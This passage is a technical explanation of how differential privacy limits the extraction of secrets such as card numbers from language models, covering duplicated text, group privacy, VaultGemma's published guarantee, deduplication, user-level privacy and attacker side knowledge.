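According to Hayes and colleagues, meaningful protection against membership inference requires ε of about 1 and δ no larger than one over the number of records. Much larger values can still protect a long random secret. When δ = 0, the attacker's chance of recovering the secret is at most e^ε · κ. Keeping that chance at or below one in a million for the card number allows e^ε to be as large as ten billion, or ε as large as 23. For a four-digit PIN, the limit reaches 100% at ε = 9.2.

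With Gaussian noise, the transition is more gradual. The next table is for a run with ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to μ = 2 and ρ = 2.

| What the attacker must guess | Baseline | Limit from the pair alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two candidates | 50% | over 99.99% | 98% |
| One of ten candidates | 10% | over 99.99% | 76% |
| One of 100 candidates | 1% | over 99.99% | 37% |
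| A random four-digit PIN | 10⁻⁴ | over 99.99% | 4.3% |
| A random 16-digit number | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A membership test can be accurate on a known document and still be too weak to extract a card number by trying every possible number. Suppose the example run continued for 50,000 steps and ρ reached 10. An attacker who already had the exact document and saw every step might then tell whether it was in the training data with up to 98.7% accuracy. But a test that wrongly accepts 1.3% of absent documents would accept more than 100 trillion wrong card numbers. To single out the right number, the attacker needs a test with a false positive rate near 10⁻¹⁶. At ρ = 10, such a test accepts the true document with probability at most 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

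Stock and colleagues looked for this effect in trained models. They trained a very simple language model on a single string of ten random digits, 10,000 times at each noise level, and found that the average leakage came close to the theoretical limit. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text containing the sentence "John Doe's credit card number is" and 16 random digits. Without noise, the model predicted the number with probability 67%. With noise, the leakage was negligible until they made the sentence more frequent than other text, by a factor of up to 280. Even then, their attack could not fully recover the number at the lowest noise level. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence than the limit itself, because a better attack might have extracted more.

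#### Where the argument fails

The protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty, so it disappears when the attacker has a short list of candidates. When Hayes and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the training gradients without any candidates, the attack began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. With ten candidates, an attack came close to the theoretical limit at ε = 10, where the table above gives a limit of 76%.

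Balle and colleagues prove that a weak guarantee cannot protect every record against an attacker who has narrowed it down to two candidates, because this is as demanding as protecting against membership inference. For example, if an attacker can tell which of any two equally likely records was in the training data at most 51% of the time, the training procedure must satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02.

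Membership in a dataset is sometimes sensitive in itself. Balle and colleagues give the example of health data, where a person's presence may reveal that they were tested or treated for a condition. On a social network, by contrast, membership is often public and only the private photos and messages need protection. A developer who trains on messages from a clinic could not justify a large ε by arguing that nobody can reconstruct a whole message.

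The argument also gives developers an incentive to assume that secrets are hard to guess. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a baseline chosen too low makes the reported risk look smaller than it is, and ask developers to justify the baseline with realistic threats.

### From one record to the whole corpus

A limit of one in a million for a single document sounds small, but a training set can contain billions of documents. Suppose the attacker makes one guess for each of N records, and each record contains its own secret with baseline κ. The expected number of correct guesses is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the successes are independent. It is therefore at most

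N · (e^ε · κ + δ) = N · e^ε · κ + N · δ.

The figures in *VaultGemma* give a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and an N of about 12.7 billion sequences, so N · δ is about 1.4. If every sequence contains a different random 16-digit number, the first term adds about 0.00001. The published (ε, δ) guarantee therefore does not rule out an attacker who recovers about 1.4 of these numbers on average.

This figure is an upper bound, not a prediction of what leaks from VaultGemma. It also does not determine how leaks are distributed across runs. VaultGemma's (ε, δ) guarantee allows a procedure that publishes each sequence independently with probability δ, which would expose one or two sequences in a typical run. It also allows a procedure that publishes the entire corpus with probability δ and otherwise nothing. This second procedure has the same average, but it would expose nothing in almost every run and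 all 12.7 billion sequences in about one run in nine billion.

DP-SGD does neither of these things, and its Rényi divergence rules them out. Multiplying the earlier Rényi limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per card number by 12.7 billion gives an average of at most about 0.00025 recovered numbers. As with the single card number, nearly all of the difference comes from the δ in the published (ε, δ) pair.

Gomez and colleagues describe a common convention of setting δ to 1/Nᶜ with c greater than 1, which keeps N · δ below 1. With N estimated at 12.7 billion sequences, VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/N. Google could have reported a smaller δ with a larger ε for the same model, so the choice of δ affects the calculated ceiling but not how much the model leaks.

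An attacker may not care whose secret they obtain. Cummings and colleagues define a version of the reconstruction game for this case, in which the attacker knows only the general distribution of the data and succeeds if the guess is close enough to any record in the dataset. The baseline probability of success is much higher in this version. If the corpus contained 12.7 billion different card numbers, a random guess made without any model would match one of them with probability about 1.3 in a million. The sum over records also covers this attacker, whose single guess matches some number in VaultGemma's corpus with probability at most 0.00025.

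### Accounting for each record separately

All the limits so far assume that the record's gradient has the full clipped length C at every step. Many records contribute much less. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate the privacy loss of each record from its own gradients. With full batches, the calculation for record i is

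ρᵢ = Σₜ ‖ḡᵢ,ₜ‖² / (2σ²C²),

where ḡᵢ,ₜ is the record's clipped gradient at step t. If the length is always C, this equals the usual T/(2σ²). A record whose gradient has length C for the first 100 steps of the example run and C/10 for the remaining 900 would have a ρᵢ of about 0.022, a ninth of the total of 0.2.

This accounting doesn't change the training or the worst-case guarantee. It applies to the sequence of models the run actually produced, because the gradients depend on those models. The ordinary guarantee has to hold for every dataset and every possible course of training, so it doesn't get tighter when gradients happen to be short.

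An exact calculation requires the gradient of every record at every step, including records outside the current batch. Yu and colleagues reduced the computation by measuring the gradients' lengths only at intervals and rounding them. The resulting estimates closely matched the exact values in their tests. They also tried clipping each record's gradient to its latest estimated length, which changes the training slightly but makes the calculated values exact.

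On the benchmark datasets tested, most records had a smaller ε than the worst-case figure, but records that the model predicted poorly at the end of training tended to have the largest ε. Among ten classes of images, the class with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 44.2% higher than the class with the highest accuracy. In a test on photographs of faces, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35.1% higher than the group with the highest.

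The same mechanism should apply to text. Once a model has learned to predict ordinary sentences well, their gradients are small and add little to ρᵢ. A random card number does not become predictable from other documents, so its gradient can stay large until the model memorizes the number. The reduction in ρᵢ is therefore smallest for the document that most needs protection, and the developer should still use the full ρ of 0.2 for it.

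Che and colleagues tested whether individual values of ε predict which records a procedure memorizes, and found a rank correlation of 0.998 across 500 simulated records. The procedure was a simple randomized one whose leakage follows directly from ε, so the result confirms the formula but provides little evidence of how well such values would predict memorization in a language model.

The individual values are private because the accountant computes them from the records without adding noise. A published list with a very high ε for one document would reveal that the training data included the document and that it was unusual to the model. The document's owner could learn the value safely if the developer had already released all the intermediate models, since the owner could then compute the gradients from those models and the document. The developer would have to add noise to publish even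 an average over all documents, and count the additional privacy loss.

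## Text that occurs more than once

A guarantee for one record also covers text that several records share, but it weakens with every copy. For the card number and ρ = 0.2, the limit on an attacker's chance of success rises from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with one copy to 4 × 10⁻⁷ with five and 8% with ten. With fourteen or more copies, the formula no longer limits that chance.

### Group privacy

Suppose k documents contain the card number. The control game must then leave out all k of them to remove the number entirely, so the proof must compare two datasets that differ in k records. The guarantee for such a comparison is called group privacy.

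In the example run, every step uses the whole dataset, so all k copies contribute to every sum. Identical documents have identical gradients, and after clipping they can shift the sum by kC in one direction. The noise still has standard deviation σC, so each step costs

(kC)² / (2σ²C²) = k²/(2σ²),

and the whole run costs k²ρ.

Bun and Steinke prove that k²ρ is enough for any procedure that satisfies ρ-zCDP, which sharpens a nearly tight result by Dwork and Rothblum. Their proof adds one record at a time. Rényi divergences do not simply add up along such a chain, but for any three distributions P, R and Q and any k above 1,

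D_α(P ‖ Q) ≤ kα/(kα − 1) · D_β(P ‖ R) + D_kα(R ‖ Q), where β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

Let P be the result of training with all k copies, R the result with one copy and Q the result with none. P and R differ in k − 1 records. If the rule already holds for k − 1 records, D_β(P ‖ R) is at most (k − 1)²ρβ, which equals (k − 1)(kα − 1)ρ. Multiplying by kα/(kα − 1) gives k(k − 1)ρα. R and Q differ in one record, so the last term is at most kρα. The two bounds add up to k²ρα, so the rule also holds for k records.

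With k²ρ in place of ρ, the extraction limit becomes

Pr[win] ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − k√ρ)²).

The limit on extracting text that occurs k times disappears once k reaches √(ln(1/κ)/ρ), which is 13.6 for the card number. The sharper limit for Gaussian noise becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + k√(2ρ)), which stays below 1 for every k but soon gets too close to 1 to be useful.

| Copies of the card number | Total ρ | Limit from ρ alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
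|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 20 | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| 13 | 33.8 | 94% | 50% |
| 14 | 39.2 | none | 74% |

A simple procedure comes close to these figures. It counts how often each of the 10¹⁶ possible card numbers occurs in the data, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.58 to every count, and publishes the results. One document changes one count by 1, so ρ is 0.2. An attacker picks the number with the highest noisy count. Among 10¹⁶ noise values, the largest is usually about 13. If no other number occurs in the data, the attacker therefore picks a card number with ten copies about 3% of the time, one with 13 copies nearly half the time, and one with 20 copies almost always. Bun and Steinke prove more generally that under ρ-zCDP, accurate counts for T possible values require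 a dataset of at least the order of √(ln T/ρ) records, which has the same form as the copy threshold.

#### Copies in separate batches

The factor k² applies when all the copies are in the same batch. If step t includes mₜ copies, the overall privacy parameter is the sum of mₜ²/(2σ²) over all steps. Ten copies in one batch give 100/(2σ²), while ten copies in ten different batches, each with fresh noise, give 10/(2σ²).

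If two models train on separate halves of the data, each with ρ = 0.2, and each half contains one copy of a card number, the total ρ for that number is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for a single model trained on both copies with ρ = 0.2.

Random batches are less favourable than this linear rule suggests. In VaultGemma's run, seven copies of a sequence would enter about 29 batches in total, and the chance that any batch contained two of them is only about 0.35%. But the more batches contain a text, the harder it is to hide which ones do. If a batch includes each record with probability q, it contains at least one of k copies with probability about kq. When the privacy loss per step is small, it scales with the square of that probability, so it again grows by a factor of about k².

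### Copies under an (ε, δ) guarantee

For an (ε, δ) pair, the calculation applies the definition once for every copy. Each application multiplies the probability by e^ε and adds δ, and later applications also multiply the δ terms from earlier ones. After k applications, ε has become kε, and δ has become

δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The example run satisfies ε = 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For a text that occurs twice, ε rises to 7.0 and δ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. With four copies, δ is 0.04, and with five it exceeds 1, so the (ε, δ) guarantee no longer protects the text at all. According to Bun and Steinke, such a guarantee stops protecting a text at roughly ln(1/δ)/ε copies, which is 3.9 here.

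A developer who knows ρ can avoid most of this loss by multiplying ρ by k² before converting it to ε. Five copies then give ρ = 5 and ε = 21.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The attacker's chance of recovering the card number is at most e^21.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ + 10⁻⁶, or about 1.2 in a million.

When δ = 0, Che and colleagues find that a secret with k copies needs a min-entropy of about kε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ) bits to keep the success rate of an attacker with m guesses at or below τ. Each copy therefore adds about 1.44ε bits to the min-entropy required. With ε = 1, one guess and a limit of one in a million, the card number's 53.2 bits are enough for 23 copies.

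They also calculate how copies affect memorization scores. Such a score lies between 0 and 1, and might be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The quantity of interest is how much higher the score is, on average, when a text was in the training data than when another text took its place. For a single record and δ = 0, this difference is at most tanh(ε/2). Replacing ε with kε gives tanh(kε/2) for k copies, which is valid but too high. The exact maximum is

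- 1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k, and
- 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) for odd k.

With two copies and ε = 1, the maximum score is 0.632, compared with 0.762 from the simpler formula. Publishing the number of copies with suitable noise achieves the exact maximum, and measured scores in simulations matched it for up to six copies. The correction is small, and it does not change the figures for the card number, because it concerns scores rather than extraction and because DP-SGD has a positive δ.

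### What counts as a copy

The number k counts the records that contain the secret, however many times it appears in each. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number appears ten times in one training sequence. DP-SGD still clips that sequence's gradient to length C, so k is 1 and the limit at ρ = 0.2 is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. If the phone number appears once in each of ten sequences, k is 10 and the limit is 90%. At eleven sequences there is no limit, which is fewer than for a sixteen-digit secret because ten digits are easier to guess.

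#### Long documents

According to *VaultGemma*, each of the model's 1,024-token training sequences could contain several short documents or part of a long one. A card number that appears once in a long report will normally fall into a single sequence, so the report's length doesn't affect the number's protection. A patient's name that recurs throughout a 10,000-token report will appear in about ten sequences. If the patient wants to hide the whole report, every sequence that contains part of it counts, whether or not the name appears there.

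Packing can also work in a person's favour, because two short emails with the same phone number count as one record if they end up in the same sequence. But this depends on how the program happened to arrange the text, which the people in the data can't find out.

#### Paraphrases and near-duplicates

A paraphrase that still contains the card number counts as a full copy in the proof, which allows for the worst possible gradients. Real gradients from different documents point in different directions. If k clipped gradients all have length C and the cosine of the angle between any two is c, their sum has length C · √(k + k(k − 1)c), and one full-batch step costs

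(k + k(k − 1)c) / (2σ²).

With c = 1, this is the k² rule. With c = 0, the privacy loss grows linearly with k, even though the copies share a batch. With c = 0.5, ten copies would have 55 times the privacy loss of one copy, rather than 100 times. A developer cannot assume in advance that c is below 1, because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-duplicates matter. They further trained four small language models on text that contained 100-token test passages along with altered versions of them. They worked out how many exact copies would have made the original passage equally easy to detect with membership inference. An altered version with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.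 In one model, a version with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens counted for 0.83. They found a similar effect on extraction.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases by three other language models counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy, and those that kept more of the original phrases counted for more. These figures are for whole passages, though. If every paraphrase of an email about a payment kept all sixteen digits of the card number, the number could be easier to extract than the rest of the email.

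#### Other people's messages

A person's private details often appear in text that somebody else wrote. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If each email is a record, the information about Bob's surgery is in as many records as there are emails that mention it. Grouping emails by sender puts all of Bob's own messages in one record, but Alice's email is still in hers. If five colleagues write to Bob about the surgery and he replies to each, the information is in six records, so k is 6 even under the guarantee for senders.

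### Repeated documents in VaultGemma

Google deliberately repeated some documents in VaultGemma's training data. The data came from sources of differing quality, and the developers sampled documents from each source according to a weight. *VaultGemma* reports that a single document could enter the mixture up to seven times, although the number was below three for most sources. The privacy guarantee treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record.

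If a card number appears once in each of seven sequences, ε rises from 2 to 14 and δ from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The attacker's chance of recovering the number is then at most about one in 48,000, compared with about one in nine billion for a single copy. With twelve copies the limit is 46%, and with thirteen the guarantee sets no limit. Two websites that carry the same document could together supply fourteen copies if Google's program sampled each version seven times.

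These figures use the general conversion for (ε, δ) pairs, which must hold for every procedure. Tighter group calculations exist for DP-SGD, so VaultGemma may well protect a text with thirteen copies, but the published pair alone is not enough to prove it.

### Repetition and extraction in ordinary models

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (November 2026) reported a controlled test of repetition. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each address or number and had to get the model to complete it.

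Without privacy protection, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the items with 5 copies, 64% of those with 10 and 95% of those with 20. Gemma 2 2B revealed 47% with 5 copies and 88% with 10. Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero up to 10 copies and then rose to 62% at 50. VaultGemma, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy but which was fine-tuned here without it, reached 46% at 50 copies.

Different items appeared at different frequencies, so some groups might have been easier to extract for other reasons. Noor and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 items at every frequency. Average extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with 5, 90% with 10 and 98% with 50, which shows that repetition caused most of the increase.

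Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise raised the number of copies needed for extraction in some models but did not prevent extraction. With clipping, Llama revealed 39% of the items at 20 copies, compared with 95% without it, but still revealed all of them at 50 copies. Gemma 3 revealed more at 50 copies with clipping (83%) than without it (62%). Clipping limits how much one copy can change the model in a step, but without noise the combined effect of 50 copies is not hidden.

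With noise set for ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the attacks recovered nothing from any of the four models, even for items with 50 copies. This is much better protection than the guarantee implies, since it no longer gives a useful bound at four copies. The result also depends on the attacks, which took the most probable continuation and ten random samples for each item.

The noise cut VaultGemma's accuracy on a three-way language inference task from 64% with clipping alone to 32%, no better than guessing. A model that has learned so little is unlikely to repeat phone numbers. Gemma 2 still revealed nothing even though its accuracy fell less, from 86% to 74%.

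Real data show the same pattern, with less control over other causes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* counted how often each Enron email address occurred in the training text of GPT-J. Attacks recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (0.17%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (26.9%). The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. The 20% of addresses that occurred at least 14 times made up 83% of those recovered. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 1.4% to 26.3%.

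Many of the repeats came from email signatures, which people send with every message and others quote in their replies. One person's number can therefore appear dozens of times without anyone deciding to publish it.

The number of copies that leads to memorization varies with the model and the text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained models with three billion parameters on book excerpts that appeared up to 128 times. The models memorized little of the text that was repeated only a few times, and longer passages were harder to extract. A developer cannot assume that a number of copies found safe in one experiment is safe for another model.

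### Removing duplicates

The easiest response is to remove repeated text before training. In 2021, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found that models trained on deduplicated web text showed about ten times less memorization than a model trained on the original. In the example run, reducing the copies of the card number from ten to one would lower the limit from 8% to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

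A common deduplication method removes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, but many secrets are shorter. VaultGemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a 16-digit card number takes up 16 tokens. If the number recurs in ten otherwise different emails, this method leaves all ten copies in place. A separate search for card numbers could find them, but diagnoses and rumours have no comparable pattern to search for.

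Near-duplicates also survive deduplication. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens whose developers had removed almost half of the original data as duplicate documents. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. For a sample of 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, they estimated that each sequence had an average of 3,000 further versions with about 10% of the tokens changed. Removing every version that shared a run of 50 tokens with the original would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of the original.

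The team chose those sequences because they were repeated so often, so a typical passage would have far fewer near-duplicates. Some of the repetition is harmless, as in Wikipedia articles on French villages that follow the same template. But invoices and medical letters also follow templates, and the few words that differ between copies may be private.

Matching shorter strings would catch more copies but could delete valuable text and leave gaps in documents. Some developers also want repetition, as Google did when it gave better sources more weight.

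Deduplication can complicate the privacy proof too. Suppose a program drops every document that closely resembles one it has already kept. A new document near the start of the dataset might resemble two later ones that do not resemble each other. The program would keep the new document and drop the other two, so one added record would change the cleaned dataset by three. For the example run, a developer who states only the ρ of 0.2 for the cleaned dataset leaves out that the guarantee for the original data would have to use 3² × 0.2 = 1.8.

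### More noise or larger records

A developer who expects up to k copies can multiply the noise by k to bring k²ρ back to its one-copy value. For ten copies, the noise multiplier in the example run would have to rise from 50 to 500. A pattern that moves the sum by 1,000 would then shift it by two standard deviations of the noise instead of twenty. Alternatively, the developer could keep the noise multiplier at 50 and stop after 10 steps instead of 1,000.

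Another approach is to make the record larger, so that it includes all the copies. If the record is a document, or everything a user wrote, the program has to combine the gradients of all the sequences in it before clipping the result. The usual accounting then applies, and a user with thousands of messages has the same ρ as a user with one.

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped 240,173 Enron training emails by sender. The median sender had two emails, but the mean was 13.2 and the maximum 5,049. A privacy guarantee for single emails would mean almost nothing for the person who sent 5,049 of them.

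They compared two ways of protecting a whole sender. The first keeps at most k emails per sender and adds enough noise to cover a group of k emails. The other draws senders at random, averages the gradients of several of each sender's emails, and clips the average. Both lose information because they limit how much the most active senders contribute, and both have fewer units over which a common pattern can build up. Enron has only about 18,000 senders. In a full-batch run with the same clipping length and noise, a pattern common to all emails would stand out about 13 times less clearly with senders as records than with single emails as records.

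They measured the loss in model quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose from. With up to ten emails per sender and no noise, a small GPT-2 model reached 19.5. At ε = 8, group privacy with ten emails gave 28.5, and the method that averages each sender's gradients gave 29.9. At ε = 1, group privacy with five emails gave 34.3, and the averaging method gave 34.0. Using more emails per sender improved the model when ε was large, but at ε = 1 the extra noise outweighed the benefit beyond five emails. Perplexity rose much less on book summaries, with each book as the record, going from 25.6 to 27.0 at ε = 8.

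#### Messages with several owners

Neither method's guarantee for Bob covers Alice's email about his surgery, because both methods assign each email only to its sender. Ganesh and colleagues instead assign every email to its sender and all its recipients. Before training, the program selects emails so that no person is assigned more than k of them, and group privacy then covers everything Bob sent or received. In their example, Bob is assigned four of five emails. A selection in which nobody is assigned more than two keeps three of the five.

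Finding the largest possible selection is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. The team used a simple greedy method that goes through the emails and keeps each one that fits within the limit. It was competitive with more elaborate versions in most of their tests, but it favours emails with few recipients. Allowing more emails per person reduces this bias but requires more noise.

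This guarantee protects what the emails say, but not who wrote to whom, so the developer has to keep the list of senders and recipients confidential. It also depends on that list being a good guide to whose secrets an email contains. If Alice writes to Carol about Bob's surgery, the program assigns the email to Alice and Carol, so the email does not count towards Bob's limit.

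## What the attacker already knows

Someone who wants the card number may already have a receipt with its last four digits, or may know which bank issued the card. The guarantee that the document adds little to an attacker's chances holds whatever the attacker knows. But how low those chances are to begin with depends on the baseline κ, which rises with every digit the attacker knows.

The guarantee holds because outside knowledge cannot change how much evidence the model contains. An attacker who wants to know whether the document was in the training data should study the model and then multiply their earlier odds by e^Z, where Z is the privacy loss. The distribution of Z depends only on the data and the training procedure. In the example run, the evidence typically shifts the odds by a factor of about two, whether the attacker is a stranger or the customer's own bank. Doubling the odds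 is little help to an attacker facing 10¹⁶ possible numbers, but if only two are left, it can raise an even chance to about two in three.

### Ten known digits

The first six digits of a card number identify the issuer, and receipts often show the last four. That leaves six unknown digits, or a million combinations. Card numbers also contain a checksum, which only one combination in ten satisfies, so 100,000 candidates remain and κ is 10⁻⁵.

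| What the attacker knows | Candidates | Limit at ρ = 0.2 | Limit at ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the digits | 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The first six | 10¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.9% |
| The first six and last four | 10⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% |
| The same ten digits and the checksum | 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% |

At ρ = 0.2, the limit is 17 times the baseline for 100,000 candidates and 190 times the baseline for a completely unknown number. The better-informed attacker can therefore gain relatively less from the model, even though the limit is about nine billion times as high. If this attacker can also test 100 candidates by attempting payments, the baseline is 0.1% and the limit is 0.86%.

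With ρ = 10, the ten known digits remove nearly all the protection. The sharper limit for Gaussian noise only lowers the 95% figure to 58%. A developer who accepted ρ = 10 because card numbers have sixteen digits would in effect be assuming that nobody has seen a receipt showing some of those digits.

The choice between ρ and a single (ε, δ) pair also matters much less here. For a completely unknown number, the pair ε = 3.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ gave a limit 50 million times as high as the one from ρ. For 100,000 candidates, the pair gives a limit of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, only twice as high as the one from ρ, because δ is small compared with the baseline.

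### The informed attacker

The extraction limit assumes that the attacker knows every training record except one, an assumption also implicit in the definition of differential privacy. Balle and colleagues represent anything else the attacker knows about the missing record as a probability distribution over its possible contents. For example, if the attacker has a receipt showing the last four digits of a card number, the distribution assigns probability zero to every card number with a different ending.

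Cummings and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into what it knows about the population and what it knows about the dataset. The first ranges from only the format of the data to its full distribution, and the second from nothing to a chosen part of the records. They also ask evaluators to specify a baseline attacker for comparison, often the same attacker without access to the model.

For an attacker who knows the rest of the corpus, κ reflects everything the rest of the corpus implies about the secret, so it can be much higher than a real attacker's chance of guessing the secret before using the model. Suppose a company forms its email addresses from a first initial and a surname, and the training text contains hundreds of them. An outsider who knows an employee's name might have a 5% chance of guessing that person's address, and a 90% chance after seeing a few of the company's other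 addresses in the model's replies. This could happen even if the employee's own address isn't in the training text. For an attacker who already knew the rest of the corpus, κ would be 90% from the start, and ρ limits only the further rise that the employee's own record could cause.

#### Dwork's example

This problem predates language models. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this goal is impossible.

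In an example from Cynthia Dwork, a person's exact height is considered sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact reveals very little by itself, but the attacker can combine it with the published average to calculate her exact height.

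An attacker who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from the published average. Removing her record could not prevent this, because she does not have to be in the database. Differential privacy guarantees only that her own record, if there is one, has little effect on the published average. Dwork proposed this weaker guarantee because any database from which people learn something new could reveal a secret to someone with the right side knowledge. The same is true of a language model, and developers want people to learn general facts from it.

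### Famous passages and known openings

A passage that many documents quote has a baseline close to 1. If a model trained without one copy would complete the passage 90% of the time, the formula based on ρ = 0.2 gives no limit, and the sharper limit for Gaussian noise is 97%. The guarantee still applies, but it only means that this copy makes little difference, so the copyright holder can't rely on it to stop the model from reproducing the passage.

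*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu et al.) reports that models can complete some text they have never seen. It compares passages from a model's training data with similar passages from outside it, for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and for larger pretrained models. Training passages were easier to extract at every level of difficulty, but in both cases some of the outside passages were also easy to extract.

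An attacker who knows the opening of a document already has a prompt that extracts the rest almost as well as an optimized one. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt in 200 extractions from GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails. Searching for optimized prompts took hundreds of times more queries, and they barely outperformed the 50 original tokens before the target.

The extraction limit covers every possible prompt, so a better prompt does not raise it. Knowing the opening of a document raises the limit only if it helps the attacker guess the rest without the document. An opening such as "my card number is" does not help with sixteen random digits, so κ, the chance of guessing them, stays at 10⁻¹⁶. The opening of a standard letter can help a great deal. The following figures assume that the attacker must guess 50 tokens, each with the same chance of success.

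| Chance of guessing each token | Baseline κ for 50 tokens | Limit at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 80% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95% | 7.7% | 26% |

Two passages of equal length can have very different protection in the same model, but a test that counts matching tokens would treat them alike.

### Records that imply one another

Suppose a second training document spells out the card number in words. The two documents share no run of digits, so a search for duplicates may fail to match them, but either one reveals the number.

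There are two valid ways to calculate a limit for this case. The first compares the run with one that leaves out only the document with the digits. This keeps ρ at 0.2, but an attacker who knows the rest of the corpus has read the second document, so κ is 1 and there is no limit. The other way is to leave out both documents, which makes κ 10⁻¹⁶ again. By group privacy, ρ rises to 0.8, and the limit is 2.3 × 10⁻¹². This limit applies to an attacker who has read neither document, and it is the useful one for the customer.

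Che and colleagues take the first approach and count related text towards the baseline. Where the attacker's best guess depends on the rest of the corpus, they average κ over all possible corpora. For example, if there is a 1% chance that another document reveals the number, and nothing else reveals it, the average κ is about 1% and the limit for Gaussian noise is 4.5%. Calculating the two cases separately gives a limit of just over 1%, because the attacker is certain to succeed in one case and almost certain to fail in the other.

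#### The dispute over correlation

Researchers have argued for years about whether differential privacy assumes that records are independent. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that there is "no free lunch" in data privacy, meaning that no method can give useful results and also protect everyone without some assumption about how the data arose. Related records were among their main concerns.

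*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) discusses an example based on that work, in which Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherits some of his genes from Ada, so his answer also contains information about her.

Suppose the survey publishes the number of people with the disease, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.58, so that ρ is 0.2 for each answer. Before seeing this number, the attacker thinks Ada is equally likely to have the disease or not. If the attacker knows all the other answers and none of them is related to hers, the published number allows a correct guess at most 62% of the time. If Byron's status always matches Ada's and the attacker knows neither, the limit rises to 74%. If Ada and nine relatives all have the same status, and the attacker doesn't know it,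 the limit is 99.9%.

The guarantee holds in all three cases. With nine relatives in the survey, the attacker would be right about Ada's status 99.8% of the time even if she withdrew her answer. Her own answer makes almost no difference, as the guarantee requires, but her status is no longer private.

Tschantz and colleagues explain the dispute as a confusion between correlation and causation. Under the correlational reading, differential privacy is supposed to limit what the result reveals about Ada's status, which requires an assumption, such as that the records are independent or that the attacker already knows all the others. Under the causal reading, it limits how much the result changes when one changes Ada's answer and leaves Byron's as it is. This requires no assumption about how the records are related.

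The effect on the result depends on whether one changes Ada's answer or her actual genes. A change in her genes could affect the result through both her answer and Byron's, so the effect could be twice as large. Tschantz and colleagues connect this with Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets "about you" and secrets "from you". Differential privacy protects the information a person supplies, but not everything that is true of that person.

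The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets full of related records. But when records are correlated, the one-record figure no longer limits everything an attacker can learn about a person. Swanberg and colleagues go too far when they call independence a fundamental modelling requirement of differential privacy and write that the standard guarantee "inherently breaks down" under correlation. Their own bounds do need the secrets to be independent, because they limit everything an attacker can learn about several people at once.

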